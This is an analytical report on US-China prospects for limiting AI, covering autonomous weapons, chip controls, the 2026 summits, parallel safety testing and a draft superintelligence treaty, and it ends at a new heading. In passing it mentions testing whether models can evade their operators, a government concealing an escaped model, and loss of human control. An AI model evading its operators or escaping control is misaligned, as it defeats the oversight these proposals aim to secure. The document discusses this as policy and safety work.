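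A ship's missile defence on its automatic setting gives nearly the opposite result. It fails the first definition because nobody approves each shot. It passes the second if a sailor can switch it off. It may also pass the third, because the captain has judged in advance that anything flying at the ship at missile speed is a missile, which is usually right on the open sea. A rule requiring a person to approve every attack would therefore prohibit this fairly safe system and allow a dangerous one.

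More time per target would help, but it would remove much of the reason for using the software. Approving 300 targets takes an officer 100 minutes at twenty seconds each, but 50 hours at ten minutes each. More time also does not guarantee good judgment. In 2003 an American Patriot missile crew in the Gulf had about a minute to decide before it shot down a British Tornado, killing both airmen, after the system misidentified the aircraft as a missile. People tend to trust a machine's output when they are under pressure and cannot check it independently, a habit psychologists call automation bias.

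The experts in Geneva got around some of these disagreements in September by requiring "control and human judgment" together, which combined the word most treaty supporters use with the one Washington prefers. Italy's delegate explained that people could exercise them "directly or indirectly", according to the United Nations transcript. The American policy already fits that description, and China's probably does too. The experts' report leaves out details that would make the phrase a rule specific enough for an army to break. Panama's delegate regretted that it gave no guidance on how to apply human judgment and control in practice, and France's listed other gaps, including limits on a weapon's ability to change the parameters of its own mission.

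Verifying compliance would be harder than agreeing on a definition. An inspector can count missiles, but a drone that needs human approval to strike may look exactly like one that doesn't, and a software update can quickly turn the first into the second. A military could record every approval, but the record would show only that someone approved the strike, not whether they had thought about it. No army would give a rival its strike logs during a war.

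### The case for a ban and the military objections

Supporters of a binding ban argue that deciding whether to kill someone requires judgment about a particular situation. A surrendering soldier may still be carrying a rifle, and a farmer may carry one to guard his animals. If the example drone kills the farmer, it is unclear who is responsible, because the programmer never saw him and the officer chose only the square. A treaty could settle this by requiring a named commander to answer for each attack.

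They also argue that delay makes a ban harder, because armies plan and train around the weapons they have. Deen reports that Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, warned that autonomous weapons could soon become widely accessible. Unlike nuclear weapons, they need no rare materials. If two armies' machines react to each other faster than officers can follow, a skirmish over a disputed reef could escalate before either government has decided to fight.

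The most practical military objection to binding rules is that autonomous weapons can keep working when radio links are jammed. In Ukraine, both armies constantly jam the links that remotely piloted drones need, so a drone that can finish its attack alone is much more useful. In 2023 the Pentagon announced a programme called Replicator to field thousands of autonomous systems within two years, explicitly to offset China's larger numbers of ships, missiles and troops. A war over Taiwan would involve heavy jamming, so the American and Chinese militaries both have reason to think they would be worse off without such weapons if the other side had them.

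Commanders also want autonomy for defence, because people cannot react fast enough to dozens of incoming missiles. This is a good objection to banning all autonomous weapons, but few governments want to do that. The Red Cross has proposed banning autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or designed to attack people, and restricting the rest by target, place and duration. That proposal would let ships keep their missile defences.

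Some officials add that autonomous weapons may kill fewer civilians because software does not panic or seek revenge. This may be true in some settings, such as attacks on tanks in open country. The argument is much less convincing in towns, where a machine has to distinguish fighters from civilians, and it does not show that the machine should operate without supervision.

The remaining objection, as with AI treaties in general, is that a rival would cheat. Gordon Chang, an American critic of Beijing, told Fox News after the 2023 Biden–Xi meeting that probably neither country would allow the monitoring of military software needed for enforcement. He also feared that the United States would give up its advantage in targeting. Chang is right about the monitoring. The ban on blinding lasers has had no monitoring either, yet no army is known to have used them widely since. But an army would gain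 very little by cheating on that ban, while secretly building autonomous drones might help it win a war. An unverified ban seems realistic only for the weapons that both militaries value least, and those are roughly the weapons that China's paper would ban.

Governments that want binding rules could negotiate a treaty without the great powers. They did this for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, after the CCW talks disappointed them. Løvold thinks they must now do the same for autonomous weapons. South Africa, which also wants binding rules, warned in September against leaving the CCW, because the countries with the most advanced weapons are in it. Neither the United States nor China joined the mine or cluster munition treaty. Supporters hoped the bans would shame non-members into compliance, and for some years American policy on mines moved closer to the treaty.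 But the United States sent Ukraine cluster munitions in 2023 and approved sending it anti-personnel mines in 2024.

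## How have the tensions since 2024 changed what is feasible?

Tension between the United States and China since 2024 has made a binding limit on AI harder to reach, mainly in three ways. Either government may stop talks on AI to punish the other for something unrelated, most likely Taiwan. Both highly value a lead in AI, as their contest over chips shows. Both also have reason to doubt that a promise would outlast the next crisis or the next American president.

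Tension is only part of the explanation, though. Biden and Xi agreed on their sentence about AI and nuclear weapons in 2024, when relations were difficult, and much friendlier summits in 2026 produced no binding limit on AI.

### Taiwan and the suspended nuclear talks

On 17 July 2024 China announced that it was putting off a second round of nuclear arms-control talks with the United States. The first round was in November 2023. A foreign ministry spokesman, Lin Jian, blamed American arms sales to Taiwan, which the ministry said had "seriously compromised the political atmosphere" for the talks, according to DW's *China halts US nuclear arms talks over Taiwan weapons sales* (2024).

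Liang (2024) reported in *China Ties Nuclear Talks to Taiwan Arms Sales* that Washington had approved four arms packages for Taiwan since the first round of nuclear talks. The packages included military electronics, spare parts for fighter aircraft, and drones, and totaled just over $1 billion. Congress had also set aside $2 billion to help Taiwan buy weapons. When China tied nuclear talks to these sales, the State Department replied that doing so "undermines strategic stability".

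Diplomats call this tactic linkage. China used it more broadly in August 2022, when it cancelled military meetings and suspended climate talks because Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, had visited Taiwan. American officials want to keep talks about avoiding war separate from other disputes. To Chinese officials, that separation can look like a way for the United States to arm Taiwan without consequences. The more American officials value an AI dialogue, the more leverage China gains by withholding it.

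Taiwan was probably not the only reason for the suspension. China may also have expected little from the talks, and so had little to lose by stopping them. *China Suspended Nuclear Arms Control Talks With the US. Here's Why* (Kulacki, 2024) pointed to the disappointing results of earlier official and unofficial talks. In January 2024 a White House official was still urging Beijing to respond to American ideas for reducing risk. Lin announced the suspension when a reporter asked about American complaints that China was refusing to engage (Xinhua, *China*, 2024).

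In October 2024 the United States approved roughly $2 billion more in arms for Taiwan, nearly twice the total of the four earlier packages. Three weeks later, Xi still agreed to the sentence on human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. China evidently chooses when to let disputes over Taiwan block arms-control cooperation. It may have accepted the sentence because it required no concessions and let Xi appear as Biden's equal, whereas detailed talks could have led to questions about China's growing arsenal.

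Governments are most tempted to link cooperation to unrelated disputes in a crisis, which is also when an AI incident channel would matter most. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart, although the two militaries had set up a line for such calls. A binding duty to answer would offer only limited protection. International law gives governments few grounds for suspending a treaty over an unrelated dispute, but Russia suspended New START partly because of the war in Ukraine.

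### The price of Taiwan in 2026

Xi put Taiwan first at the Beijing summit in May 2026, calling it "the most important issue" and warning of "clashes and even conflicts", according to CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump’s Visit to China*. Trump then told Fox News that arms sales to Taiwan were a "very good negotiating chip". His secretary of state, Marco Rubio, said American policy had not changed.

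The remark worried some of Trump's allies. In *Predictability Without Breakthrough*, a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Harding (2026) warned that delaying arms sales to please Beijing would be "a grave strategic miscalculation". President Reagan's government had assured Taiwan in 1982 that it had not agreed to consult China about such sales. Harding also thought China might call future sales a breach of the "strategic stability" the two presidents had agreed on. Chinese officials now cite that phrase as the reason for talking about AI, so a large arms sale would give them an argument for stopping the talks.

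In Shenzhen, Xi again urged Trump to do the right thing on Taiwan. According to Xinhua, cited in Outlook India's *Trump Xi Taiwan* (2026), Trump answered that the United States does not support Taiwan's independence. This is the standard American wording, but Beijing would prefer Washington to say it "opposes" independence. If China asked for that change in return for an AI agreement, an American president would have to defend a concession on Taiwan as well as a limit on American companies. Senators who might accept the limit could then reject the whole deal.

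Trade disputes, like Taiwan, could interrupt the AI talks. The talks began within the trade consultations, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), so a collapse of the trade truce could end them too, unless the two governments first gave them their own officials and timetable.

### Two years of chip controls

TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes most of the advanced AI chips that American companies design. The United States has restricted China's access to these chips since October 2022, and China has responded by using its control over minerals that Western factories need.

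| Date | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Restricts 24 more types of chipmaking equipment and three types of software; puts 140 more organisations on a restricted list | Bans exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States |
| April 2025 | Stops sales of Nvidia's H20 chip; raises tariffs to 145 percent | Requires licences for seven rare earths; raises tariffs to 125 percent |
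| July–August 2025 | Allows the H20 again, for 15 percent of the revenue | Discourages companies from buying it |
| October–November 2025 | Suspends a rule that extended its controls to subsidiaries of listed companies | Suspends its newest rare-earth controls and the December 2024 mineral ban |
| December 2025–January 2026 | Allows licensed sales of the stronger H200, for a 25 percent share | Holds up purchases |
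| October 2026 | No major new rule | Proposes export controls on 23 AI technologies |
| November 2026 | Restricts Chinese use of American chips in foreign data centres | Has vowed to retaliate against such curbs |

The controls of 2 December 2024 came sixteen days after Biden and Xi agreed on their sentence. They were the Biden administration's third major update in three years, according to The Asia Group's *Updated U.S. Export Controls on Advanced Chips Seek to Close Loopholes* (2024). China responded the next day. Besides the ban on the three metals, it barred exports to the American military of any goods with both civilian and military uses and tightened its checks on graphite, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *BIS Further Targets China's Ability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024). The metals ban ended on 9 November 2025, according to Global Trade Alert's database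 entry *China*.

American policy then changed direction several times. In January 2025 Biden issued a last rule limiting how many advanced chips most countries could buy, and Trump's officials scrapped it in May. They had already stopped Nvidia from selling China the H20, a chip designed to comply with the earlier controls, but they let sales resume three months after stopping them. In October, Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, and agreed on a truce of about a year. According to Paul Triolo, one of the specialists in DigiChina's forum, each side pledged to avoid steps that the other would see as a major escalation.

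The H200 went on sale to China under licence after that truce, but few have sold. AsiaOne reported that Bessent spoke in November 2026 of "a paucity of orders" and said China was trying to build its own chips, though its chipmakers were probably many years behind. Lizzi Lee, another contributor to the DigiChina forum, described a dispute inside the Chinese government. China's leading AI companies want the computing power, while security officials fear dependence on American technology. The chips would also tie Chinese AI more closely to factories in Taiwan.

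On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department restricted remote computing, in which Chinese companies rent American chips located in other countries. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) reported that overseas data centres serving companies in China must now identify their users, and that chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil need additional licences. Tang reported that the rule took effect immediately, but AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) gave the date as 19 November, the day the presidents met. The week before the rule was announced, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned over his ties to a Chinese executive whose former company, Megaspeed, is suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China.

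### China's own controls

China's draft export controls of 16 October 2026 suggest that the country now sees its AI as something to guard. The draft would ban exports of the core technology in large models trained on sensitive national data, and in AI agents that serve defence, core government work or critical infrastructure, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). Other AI technologies would need an export licence.

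The draft has wide exceptions. Foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces, and the controls would not cover technology that developers had already released openly or described in academic papers, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) reported that the commerce ministry called the revision routine and said it was not aimed at any country. But Reuters had reported in July that Chinese authorities were discussing limits on foreign access to the country's most advanced models.

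These controls weaken Beijing's complaint that only the United States puts up technological barriers. They could also help negotiations slightly. The ministry said one aim was to prevent the misuse of systems that write and modify malicious software by themselves, which American officials also worry about. Each government now has, or is drafting, domestic rules that it could offer to coordinate with the other's.

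### Why Beijing calls the controls containment

American officials have usually described the chip controls as narrow and military. The Bureau of Industry and Security's December announcement, *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China’s Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024), said they would impair China's ability to make chips for advanced weapons, AI and advanced computing. AI and advanced computing cover much of a modern economy. In 2022 Sullivan had said that in such technologies the United States "must maintain as large of a lead as possible". A Chinese official could read that as a plan to keep China behind without assuming bad faith.

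In March 2023, Xi accused Western countries led by the United States of "all-around containment, encirclement and suppression". Later events seemed to confirm his view, as the Biden administration tightened its chip export controls each year and no Chinese promise to use the chips only for civilian AI could have satisfied Washington.

One open aim of US export controls is to preserve an American lead in AI, and this adds to Beijing's suspicion of any limit on training that Washington might propose. But "containment" is too strong a word for US policy as a whole. The United States trades hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of goods with China, and Trump has allowed sales of chips that Biden would have blocked.

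The controls have also given China more reason to make its own chips. Charlie Andrade, a student at the University of Kansas, made this argument in China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), a prize essay. Economic pressure works, he argued, only if the target can accept the consequences of giving in, and China could not accept indefinite American dominance of a technology it considers vital. China sought self-sufficiency before the controls, so they cannot be the only cause. If China succeeds, verification will become harder, because American officials will know much less about how many chips Chinese firms make than about how many Nvidia sells.

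### Could chip access buy safety measures?

An obvious bargain would be for the United States to ease its chip controls in return for China accepting inspections or limits on dangerous models. Chinese analysts often hint at something like this, but many in Washington refuse it for serious reasons.

Chips keep working for years after they are sold, even if the buyer quickly abandons the safety promises it made in return. If China took 100,000 chips and then turned inspectors away, the United States could stop further sales but could not recover the chips already delivered. The bargain would also increase the capability that the safety measures were supposed to control. Bessent argued after Shenzhen that American laboratories need to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers already use, according to AsiaOne. Someone who holds that view would expect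 the bargain to make the United States less safe.

Smuggling and actions in Congress add to the distrust. The House has passed a bill to extend export controls to remote computing. Senators have proposed letting Congress review chip licences and asking the Commerce Department to track chips after export, according to Tang. Harding wanted officials to refuse Chinese trade and investment proposals by default, unless they posed no national security risk or one that officials could fully manage. A president who offered chips in exchange for safety promises would face critics in both parties, particularly after the Nvidia scandal.

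Yet the Trump administration has already traded access to chips for other things. In July 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that renewed H20 sales were part of a deal to get rare-earth magnets from China, and the H20 and H200 arrangements both gave the U.S. government a share of the revenue. Washington therefore objects less to bargaining over chips than to accepting safety promises in return. Nobody can yet verify those promises the way a factory can count the magnets it receives. Better verification would weaken this objection.

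China's reluctance to buy the H200 is also a problem for the bargain. Lutnick said in 2025 that he wanted Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology, which gave Beijing a good reason to refuse. If China does not want the chips that Washington is willing to sell, it will not open its laboratories to get them. It might concede more for the newest chips or for chipmaking equipment, but Washington most wants to keep those.

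In theory, renting computing power to Chinese customers would address both sides' fears better than selling them hardware would. An American company could cut off a customer who broke the terms, and could see roughly how much computing the customer used. Chinese officials, though, would dislike depending on a service that Washington could switch off. The November rule makes this arrangement less likely, since it treats remote access mainly as a loophole.

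### Would a promise outlast the president?

Beijing has seen American AI policy change with the president. According to Werbach (2025), in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, Biden's officials saw AI as a race in which the United States could stay ahead but which had no visible finish, while Trump's officials see a race that can be won. The Biden view leaves room for managing risks with a rival indefinitely, but the Trump view makes any restraint before the finish look like a mistake. Trump's term ends in January 2029, and a Chinese negotiator cannot know which view the next president will take.

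The chip reversals show that policy can also change within one presidency. Trump's administration banned the H20 and allowed it again within about three months. It issued the remote-computing rule on the day Trump left for Asia to see Xi, although the two governments had promised in Busan to avoid major escalations. American officials could say that the rule only closed a gap in existing controls, while Chinese officials could call it the kind of escalation that Washington had promised to avoid.

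American officials have their own reasons to doubt that China will keep its promises. China bought well under two-thirds of the American goods and services it had promised to buy in a 2020 trade agreement, though the pandemic was partly to blame. AsiaOne reported that in 2026 China was on course to meet its soybean pledge but had delivered only a fraction of the other promised farm purchases, and that its rare-earth shipments were still far below earlier levels. Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese foreign ministry official, said China had learned not to fulfil a promise all at once: "They'll do it step by step."

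Carrying out a deal in stages works for soybeans because either side can stop after any shipment. It also works for some AI measures, such as incident reporting, where a government could report minor incidents first and serious ones later. It works badly for inspections that expose secrets, because a country cannot take back what inspectors have learned. It also works badly for a training limit, because the first country to stop training falls behind if the other continues.

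In September the two governments extended their trade truce, but only until 10 January 2027. Xinhua's list of the September results includes the extension without a date. Negotiators who renew tariff terms for months at a time will struggle to persuade anyone that an AI limit would hold for ten years.

### Tense years and calm ones

If tension were the main obstacle, agreements on AI should be more ambitious when relations are good. The record since 2023 only partly fits.

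| Period | Relations | Result on AI |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 to May 2024 | Improving after the balloon crisis | Talks in Geneva, no joint text |
| July to December 2024 | Nuclear talks suspended, new chip controls and mineral bans | One agreed sentence on nuclear weapons |
| Spring 2025 | Trade war, with tariffs above 100 percent | Nothing |
| May to November 2026 | Three warm summits, chip dispute continues | A dialogue, a promised incident channel and a disputed military understanding |

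The United States and China can reach some agreements even when relations are tense, and warmer relations do not guarantee a binding one. The 2026 summits produced more items than all of 2024, but neither government accepted a limit on what it could build, and only the 2024 text is a jointly agreed statement of principle.

Comparing these four periods cannot show how much difference tension made. There are too few of them, and other things changed between them: Trump replaced Biden, AI became much more capable, and officials had been negotiating the sentence of November 2024 since the calmer months before it. It is also hard to label a period tense or calm, because the presidents can be friendly while their governments remain in dispute. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) described the leaders holding hands and briefly hugging while their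 governments still disagreed about AI chips and export controls. After the Washington summit, *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (ChinaFile, 2026) listed Taiwan and technology competition among the unresolved questions. A real settlement of these disputes might make a binding limit much easier to reach, but nobody has been able to test this.

The Cold War cases are also mixed. In May 1972 the United States mined the harbours of North Vietnam, a Soviet ally, and damaged Soviet ships. Leonid Brezhnev still received Nixon in Moscow two weeks later and signed the first limits on long-range missiles. In January 1980, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, President Carter asked the Senate to delay its vote on the next missile treaty, and the vote never took place. Tension seems to do more damage when an agreement still needs votes from people who are angry about something else,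 which would be a particular danger for an AI treaty in the Senate.

### Does shared danger bring rivals together?

Some analysts expect fear to bring about the cooperation that good relations have not. Werbach recalled that the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated against accidental nuclear war because both saw that such a war would be a disaster for them. Andrade applied the same reasoning to AI, writing that neither government gains if the other suffers a catastrophic AI failure, and that this shared vulnerability would make a channel for reporting incidents "self-enforcing". He added that only about two dozen laboratories work at the frontier, so governments could still reach all of them.

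Events in 2026 provide some support for this. Before the Beijing summit, Anthropic gave a limited group of users access to Mythos, a model with strong cyberattack and defence abilities. Lee thought this helped push the two governments towards talks, because Chinese officials came to fear that American companies could hold such tools while Chinese telephone networks and power systems remained exposed. The DigiChina contributors wrote before the results were known, but the dialogue and the promised incident channel followed within months. China's first public warning of an intelligence explosion in a leading party journal came in November.

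The same model also provides evidence against the argument, because each side responded to the danger partly by wanting more of the technology that caused it. Chinese officials first suspected that Mythos was hype or an excuse to deny China access, according to Lee. Chinese companies then set out to build their own versions, as AsiaOne reported in October. Bessent concluded that dangerous Chinese models meant the United States must stay ahead.

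Trump has repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI threatens humanity, while Xi has been more cautious, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). Even leaders who saw the same danger might not agree to give up the systems that pose it. Werbach pointed out that many dangerous uses of AI, such as finding unknown security flaws, are valuable to armies and spies, and that neither country is likely to renounce them.

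Andrade's "self-enforcing" claim is too optimistic for similar reasons. A government that reports an escaped model also reveals a weakness in its laboratories, and it may hope to fix the problem before anyone notices. The Soviet Union said nothing publicly about the 1986 Chernobyl nuclear accident until Swedish instruments had detected the radiation. But within five months of the accident, governments had agreed on a binding convention on reporting nuclear accidents, which both the United States and China joined. Shared danger led them to accept a legal duty to warn one another quickly, but only after a disaster, and the convention did not require any of them to shut down a reactor.

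## Which forms of agreement could both governments accept?

The United States and China could both accept an arrangement in which each tests its own AI models and tells the other how. They already make political commitments, and they could probably turn their 2024 statement that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons into a binding rule. Neither would accept a broad limit on AI development today, and the agreements they could reach most easily would restrain them the least.

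### Safety in parallel

*A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) proposed "AI safety in parallel". Each country would make its own AI safer for its own reasons, whatever the other did, while officials and researchers compared notes. Sheehan thought binding agreements "with real teeth" were probably out of reach for now and treated them as a bonus.

The exchanges would let Americans and Chinese share ways of testing whether a model can discover a new pathogen or evade its operator, which would make accidents less likely in both countries. Each government would also learn what precautions the other takes. Sheehan argued that without that information, leaders will assume the other side has abandoned safety to win the race, which gives them a reason to do the same.

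Sheehan's approach does not depend on trust. An American official cannot confirm a Chinese claim to be testing for some danger, but can often tell from a detailed conversation whether the Chinese side has thought seriously about it. This is much weaker than verification, and it probably works better between engineers than between diplomats reading prepared statements.

Some safety knowledge is risky to share, because a good test for a dangerous ability can also help someone build that ability. Sheehan suggested, as a rule of thumb, that Americans should want even an adversary to adopt a technique that makes a model 25 percent safer and only 2 percent more capable. The principle is sensible but hard to apply, because nobody can reliably measure either percentage in advance. He also suggested that the two sides could discuss their general approach to testing if direct technical exchanges look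 too risky.

He also said that the United States should walk away if Chinese officials only wanted to trade safety measures for looser chip controls. He thinks a government that tests its models as a favour to a rival will do it badly. He may be right, but many Chinese analysts see chip controls as the test of American sincerity, so Beijing could lose interest in talks that exclude the controls.

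The two governments' current plans are close to Sheehan's. The Straits Times reported that in November, Bessent expected them to exchange practices for testing models before release and warned that their approaches "will not always converge".

### Testing models at home

Both countries already have systems for checking models, which they could use as parallel measures without changing their laws. Under an American executive order of 2 June 2026, developers can voluntarily give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before release. National security agencies test the models with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the Commerce Department. The tests are secret and mainly concern cyberattacks, such as finding and exploiting software flaws. CAISI cannot block a release. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*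 describes the order as the first American framework for classified evaluation of frontier models.

China requires companies to register generative AI services with the Cyberspace Administration of China, its internet regulator, and requires developers of large models to carry out security assessments. Sheehan noted that the early rules mostly protected the government's control of information, but regulators have since added rules on labelling AI-generated content and on companion chatbots, and are developing safeguards for AI agents. Sheehan thought they had done this without dramatically slowing innovation, and he advised Americans to learn from China's regulatory system while rejecting its censorship.

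Each government could start by telling the other which dangers it tests for, at what stage, and what happens when a model fails. Later, they could share how many models they had tested and how many releases they had delayed. Neither would have to hand over model weights or test questions.

The American and Chinese testing systems overlap only partly. Washington tests mostly for cyber abilities, which it is least willing to discuss with Beijing, while much of the Chinese checking concerns political content. Asia Society thought chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons might be an easier place to begin, because neither government wants terrorists or other states to get help with them. The US Energy Department's nuclear security agency has tested Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks since April 2024. A Chinese technical framework from September 2025 lists and grades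 risks, including misuse in these fields and loss of human control.

The American order covers models before release, and the Chinese rules cover services offered to the public. A company could therefore use a much stronger model internally for months without either system requiring a test.

### Who would run the dialogue?

Asia Society argued that the two governments lack suitable agencies as well as trust. It called the problem an "expertise-authority gap" because the people who know how to test frontier models have little power, while those in power lack that expertise.

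In Washington, Treasury Secretary Bessent leads the AI dialogue because it grew out of trade talks, but his staff is small and the Treasury has little background in AI. CAISI has the most testing experience in the government and has agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and xAI, but it is politically weak. In April 2026 the White House pushed out its new head after four days because he had worked at Anthropic, and in June officials reportedly told it to stop publishing evaluations while the new order took effect. The National Security Agency has influence and technical skill, but an intelligence agency is an awkward partner for talks with China. Other parts of the Commerce Department have real authority, and used export-control rules in 2026 to bar foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 model.

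China's commerce ministry said follow-up work would continue under the trade consultations, Global Times reported. Asia Society doubted that the commerce or foreign ministries could direct the army, the security services or the economic planners, whose cooperation a serious agreement would need. The internet regulator has authority over AI companies but does not specialize in frontier risks. China's nearest equivalent to CAISI, the China AI Safety and Development Association, is a network of institutes that does no testing itself, though some members do. One member, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, is on an American trade blacklist.

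The most important Chinese officials may never attend the talks. Asia Society singled out Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, who also has a senior role in the party commission that oversees the internet regulator. American negotiators might therefore spend months persuading people who cannot deliver what they promise, and Chinese negotiators who talk to the Treasury face the same risk.

The Geneva talks of 2024 offer some support for this analysis. Diplomats and White House staff ran them, and the channel did not continue under the next American president. Asia Society blamed the talks' lack of technical capacity and authority. That is probably too generous to the politicians, since a president who wanted the channel could have kept it, but this lack does explain why a summit announcement can produce so little. According to the analysis, a lasting arrangement would take at least one to two years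 to build and would combine technical channels, political oversight and a few narrow confidence-building measures.

### The 2015 promise on commercial hacking

A political commitment goes further than an exchange of information because each government tells the other how it will behave. The most useful precedent between the two countries concerns hacking. American officials had long accused the Chinese army of breaking into companies' networks and passing what it stole to Chinese competitors. In May 2014 the Justice Department charged five Chinese officers, and by August 2015 the White House was preparing sanctions. Xi sent a senior security official to Washington to negotiate.

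On 25 September 2015 Xi and President Barack Obama announced that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" the theft of trade secrets by hacking to give its companies a commercial advantage. The promise did not cover ordinary espionage, so it would not have forbidden the theft of government personnel records on more than 21 million people, which American officials had discovered that summer and suspected China of carrying out. Leaving out espionage made the promise easier for Washington to accept as well, since American agencies also spy on foreign governments.

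FireEye, an American security company, saw China-based groups break into more than 60 networks in February 2013 but fewer than ten in May 2016. The decline began in mid-2014, over a year before the promise, so the promise cannot explain all of it.

The criminal charges and the threat of sanctions may have mattered more than the promise. Xi was also reorganising the army and fighting corruption in it, which probably restrained officers who hacked companies for private profit. Or the hackers may have become harder to detect. Much of the work seems to have moved from the army to more careful hackers at the Ministry of State Security, and FireEye could count only the intrusions it noticed.

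American officials later accused China of breaking the agreement. In November 2018, Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency, said Chinese hacking had gone well beyond what the agreement allowed. The next month, the Justice Department charged two men with stealing data from more than 45 technology companies in a campaign it linked to the Ministry of State Security. The deputy attorney general, Rod Rosenstein, said such hacking violated the 2015 commitment. China denied the accusations.

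Based on this record, I think the promise helped for a year or two, mostly because the United States could catch violations and had threatened to punish them.

American companies find intruders in their own networks, but nobody gets a similar warning when a rival starts a forbidden training run. A political commitment on AI would therefore work best where the other side would notice a breach, as with a promise not to attack power grids with AI tools. Breaches of the understanding on military decisions that Bessent described after Shenzhen would be among the hardest to notice, because an enemy usually cannot tell whether a person or a program chose a target.

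### A binding rule on nuclear launch

The 2024 statement by Biden and Xi already contains the principle for a narrow binding rule. Negotiators would have to turn "the need to maintain human control" into a duty, for example that each party shall ensure that only a human being can decide to use a nuclear weapon. The agreement would also need signatures, a date of entry into force and a withdrawal clause.

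Each government would give up the right to build a machine that could launch nuclear weapons by itself. This limit on sovereignty is real but easy to accept, since leaders have little wish to hand this decision to anyone. In December 2024 Congress made it American policy that AI should not weaken the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear orders requires positive human action. Neither country would have to reveal anything, though each could give the other a little more confidence by briefly describing its procedures.

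An American president could probably conclude the agreement without Congress by arguing that it would not restrict the armed forces in a militarily significant way. Some senators would object that any rule on nuclear command is significant, but Congress could settle this dispute by passing a short law approving the agreement.

Such a rule would bind later presidents until one gave notice of withdrawal, and it would force both militaries to agree on what "decide" means. It would also give military lawyers a reason to reject proposals to automate more of the launch process. Nobody could properly verify compliance, but this matters less than usual because neither side would gain much by cheating.

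A rule that only humans may decide to launch nuclear weapons would not address the larger danger, which is that a false warning could persuade a leader to launch. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve many more missiles. If a future AI system gave a more convincing false warning and a leader ordered a launch in response, neither government would have broken the agreement, because a human made the decision. A stronger rule would also cover the systems that inform leaders, but those are much harder to open to inspection.

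The negotiations could also fail over whether to promise not to use nuclear weapons first. China has long wanted other nuclear powers to make this promise, and proposed a treaty on it in 2024. The United States refuses, partly to reassure its allies. If China insisted on combining the promise with the AI rule, it would probably get neither. The agreement also would not bind Russia, which is believed to have kept a partly automatic Soviet system for retaliating after an attack kills its leaders.

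### A draft treaty against superintelligence

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a much more ambitious agreement. They believe that AI developers are not on course to control superintelligence, and that even a 10 percent chance of human extinction would justify a halt. Their treaty would stop development until it was safe to continue, which they think could take decades. It has four main restrictions:

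- No one may carry out a training run of more than 10^24 operations.
- Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, who can check the code and data.
- Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, must be in a monitored facility.
- Governments must restrict research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or help people evade the treaty, including work on better AI chips.

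Companies could still run existing models, and the draft allows exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars. But the limit is strict. DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, took about four times as much computing as the treaty would allow.

The chip rule supports the training limit. Sixteen H100s can perform at most about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second, so they would need two years at full speed to reach 10^24 operations. Someone who stayed below the chip limit could break the training limit only very slowly, unless they secretly combined several groups of chips or found a much better algorithm. The research restrictions are partly meant to prevent both.

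The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council, which could act only by consensus. A technical body would do the daily work, and either country could veto its decisions. In an emergency, the head of that body could change the limits immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it. Neither country could be outvoted, which addresses the objection the Soviet Union raised in 1946.

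Requiring the Council's consensus to inspect a suspected secret site is also a serious weakness, because the United States or China could veto an inspection of itself. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an accused country can block an inspection only if many other countries vote with it.

Scher and colleagues partly made up for this by letting each country judge compliance for itself. Both would use their own satellites and intelligence services, and each would promise not to interfere with the other's monitoring or hide forbidden activity from it. The technical body would give both governments everything it learned. Inspectors would also stay at declared data centres. These measures should work fairly well at known sites, but the veto would matter most at undeclared ones, where a government would be most likely to cheat.

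The hardest provision for either government to accept would allow members, as a last resort, to sabotage or even bomb facilities if there were credible evidence that someone was building superintelligence there in violation of the treaty. The other members would agree not to treat a justified attack as a provocation. Scher and colleagues argued that stating this openly strengthens deterrence, since governments that feared extinction would act anyway. But the United States and China would each have to accept in advance that the other might lawfully attack its data centres. Because both have nuclear weapons, a mistaken attack could start the kind of catastrophe the treaty was meant to prevent.

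Taiwan would be another problem, because it makes most of the world's AI chips and China would not accept it as a party. The draft suggests that Taiwan could declare itself bound and admit inspectors, as it already does for nuclear materials.

The draft acknowledges that the agreement would give up the American lead, might leak secrets and would hurt industry and financial markets. Its supporters would need to persuade both governments that the danger is much greater than either now believes, and they would also need approval from the U.S. Senate or both houses of Congress.

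### How could a country leave?

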